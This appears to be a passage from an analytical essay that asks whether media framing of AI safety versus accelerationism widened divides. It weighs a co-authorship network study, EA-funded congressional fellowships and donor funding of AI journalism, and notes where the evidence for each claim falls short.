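Academic researchers had already divided the subject in much the same way. Roytburg and Miller, who mapped collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, found that 44.6% of the papers contained only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. Among authors with at least two papers, most collaborations were within their own field: 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. For every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, which gives the study's headline figure of 83.1% within a field (4.9 ÷ 5.9).

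That sum has only two groups, although Roytburg and Miller classified about half of the same authors as mixed. They must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, and both methods hide people who work on both subjects. An author's label also depends on the papers they wrote with others. A joint paper about keeping AI under human control moves each co-author towards the safety label, so co-authors will tend to have the same label even when their other interests differ.

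Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random to see how much of the pattern would remain:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The first row shows a real but not enormous gap. The second suggests that most of the dependence on a few well-connected people has little to do with safety and ethics, because it would exist in this network however the labels were assigned.

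The study can't show whether coverage widened the gap, because it has no data from before 2020 and doesn't compare the years before and after 2023. Other evidence suggests the gap is older than the framing. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2016 paper on technical problems, and ethics research to critical theory and the social study of science. Two of the conferences in their sample, on fairness and on AI ethics, were first held in 2018, four years before e/acc emerged.

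Researchers in the two fields also have their own reasons to stay apart. Many ethicists regard talk of extinction as a distraction, and some engineers find calls for justice too general to build into a system. Separate conferences, departments and funding then make it harder for them to meet. EA's influence on safety research may have contributed to this separation, but it would have done so through grants and ideas, regardless of what journalists wrote.

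Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs of convergence between the fields, which should have moved further apart after 2023 if the framing had divided them. A better test would be to calculate the share of collaborations within each field for every year, allowing for the delay between starting a project and publishing it. Until someone does this, the claim that the framing widened the divide is unsupported.

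### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. The three senators running Congress's inquiry into AI with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people to work in government.

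In this account, EA's money helped the AI industry, whereas many two-camp stories, and later the Trump administration, cast EA as the industry's opponent. The Politico report is therefore part of an older criticism of EA that does not depend on e/acc.

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for its first group of fellows, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently. Horizon took no positions on policy and refused money from donors who wanted particular results. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, which included checking AI tools for fairness and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than a technology company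 would pay, because Horizon wanted people who would stay in public service.

These rules would stop a donor from dictating a fellow's advice, but a donor can also have influence by deciding which programmes exist. If a fellowship mostly attracts people who already worry about long-term risks, nobody has to instruct them. The dispute continued in late 2025 with the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. According to the article, Horizon has said that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. That answers a charge of deliberate selection but can't show what the applicants believe. The newspaper also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

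Technology companies, as well as EA funders, helped pay for AI advisers in Congress. In December 2023 Politico examined AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed there. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of that programme's funding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. A congressional office short of technical staff might therefore have to choose between advisers paid partly by the industry and advisers paid by a foundation with views on AI risk. More public money for expert staff would make such offices less dependent on both.

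The reports made the fellows more controversial, but nobody seems to have shown that an office turned a fellow away as a result. Coverage could plausibly affect policy access, but more through reporting on EA's money than through the two-camp framing.

### Careers and access

Few people have said directly how the framing affected their careers. A candidate who fails to get a job seldom learns the real reason, and an official who avoids a meeting doesn't usually say so. Surveys have covered how FTX affected effective altruists' ties to the movement, but none seems to have covered the effect of the OpenAI coverage or the word "doomer".

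The limited testimony is mixed. In the 2025 discussion of Anthropic, an employee of the company identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too, so the label had evidently not kept them out. Another participant, who had tried to fill leadership jobs in EA, reported that some candidates had declined because they didn't want people on the movement's forum to criticise their private lives. This is a real drawback of being known as an effective altruist, but it comes from other effective altruists.

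Dario Amodei's difficulty in meeting Trump is the clearest case of lost access. Officials advised against a meeting months before the memo linking him to EA circulated, and Curi and Caputo report both personal and partisan reasons. The White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats, former Biden officials and "strange Californians", who could have been unwelcome without any connection to EA. In Britain, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day it renamed its institute.

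### Who pays for AI journalism

The field may also influence the coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to the centre between 2022 and 2026. Nearly all of it came from two major donors to work on existential risk, Coefficient Giving (89%) and Jaan Tallinn (8%).

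The dispute over this money became public in December 2025. Roush (2025) recounts in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC News about an article by a Tarbell fellow. The company objected that the Future of Life Institute, which the article mentioned, was one of Tarbell's donors. By Manifund's figures, the institute is a minor donor that has given $150,000, or about 0.6% of the total. The objection would have been stronger against Coefficient Giving, which has given Tarbell far more and also funds AI safety groups that reporters quote.

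Accelerationists and their allies complained that newsrooms were accepting free labour and favouring an ideology, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell replied that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its funding mattered, and said it kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that Tarbell has already exercised influence by choosing its fellows, which is much the same problem as Horizon's.

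The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledges that host newsrooms check fellows' facts as they would anyone else's. But accurate coverage can still be biased, because outside money can change how much a newsroom writes about a subject. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. A newsroom that loses other reporters but keeps a free AI reporter will probably give AI a larger share of its coverage, even if every article is fair.

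The sums have since grown. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell planned to spend $10 million on AI journalism. It aims to do so by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant is $480,000 for an NPR podcast by Casey Newton of Platformer and Kevin Roose, who profiled e/acc for The New York Times in 2023. NPR will receive another $250,000 separately. The NPR guide that rejected a two-sided account of the AI debate appeared a few weeks before Tarbell announced these grants, and nothing suggests that the money affected it.

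AI companies fund journalism too. OpenAI promised $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits for AI fellowships in local newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). It had already renewed its support for a local news charity with $5 million and a further $3 million in credits (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*). These grants mainly help newsrooms survive or use AI, whereas Tarbell pays for stories about AI, which gives it a more direct route to influencing coverage. But a newsroom that depends on OpenAI's money may also hesitate to investigate OpenAI. The company has also bought a media business, and The Decoder called the purchase "lobbying dressed up as journalism".

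Some funding for AI reporting comes from outside this contest. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, chose nine reporters from five continents for its 2026–27 fellowships, worth up to $25,000 each. They will investigate subjects such as surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the centre accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

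Tarbell's first recorded donations date from 2022, before the two-camp framing existed, so the framing can't explain why donors started funding AI journalism. It may have sharpened the dispute, since a critic who sees two camps can treat a reporter's fellowship as proof of membership in one of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether the money biases coverage. Researchers could compare articles by Tarbell fellows with articles by applicants who narrowly missed a place, hide the names, and record which risks each article covers and whom it quotes. Since both groups applied, any difference would be hard to attribute to the kind of person who applies.
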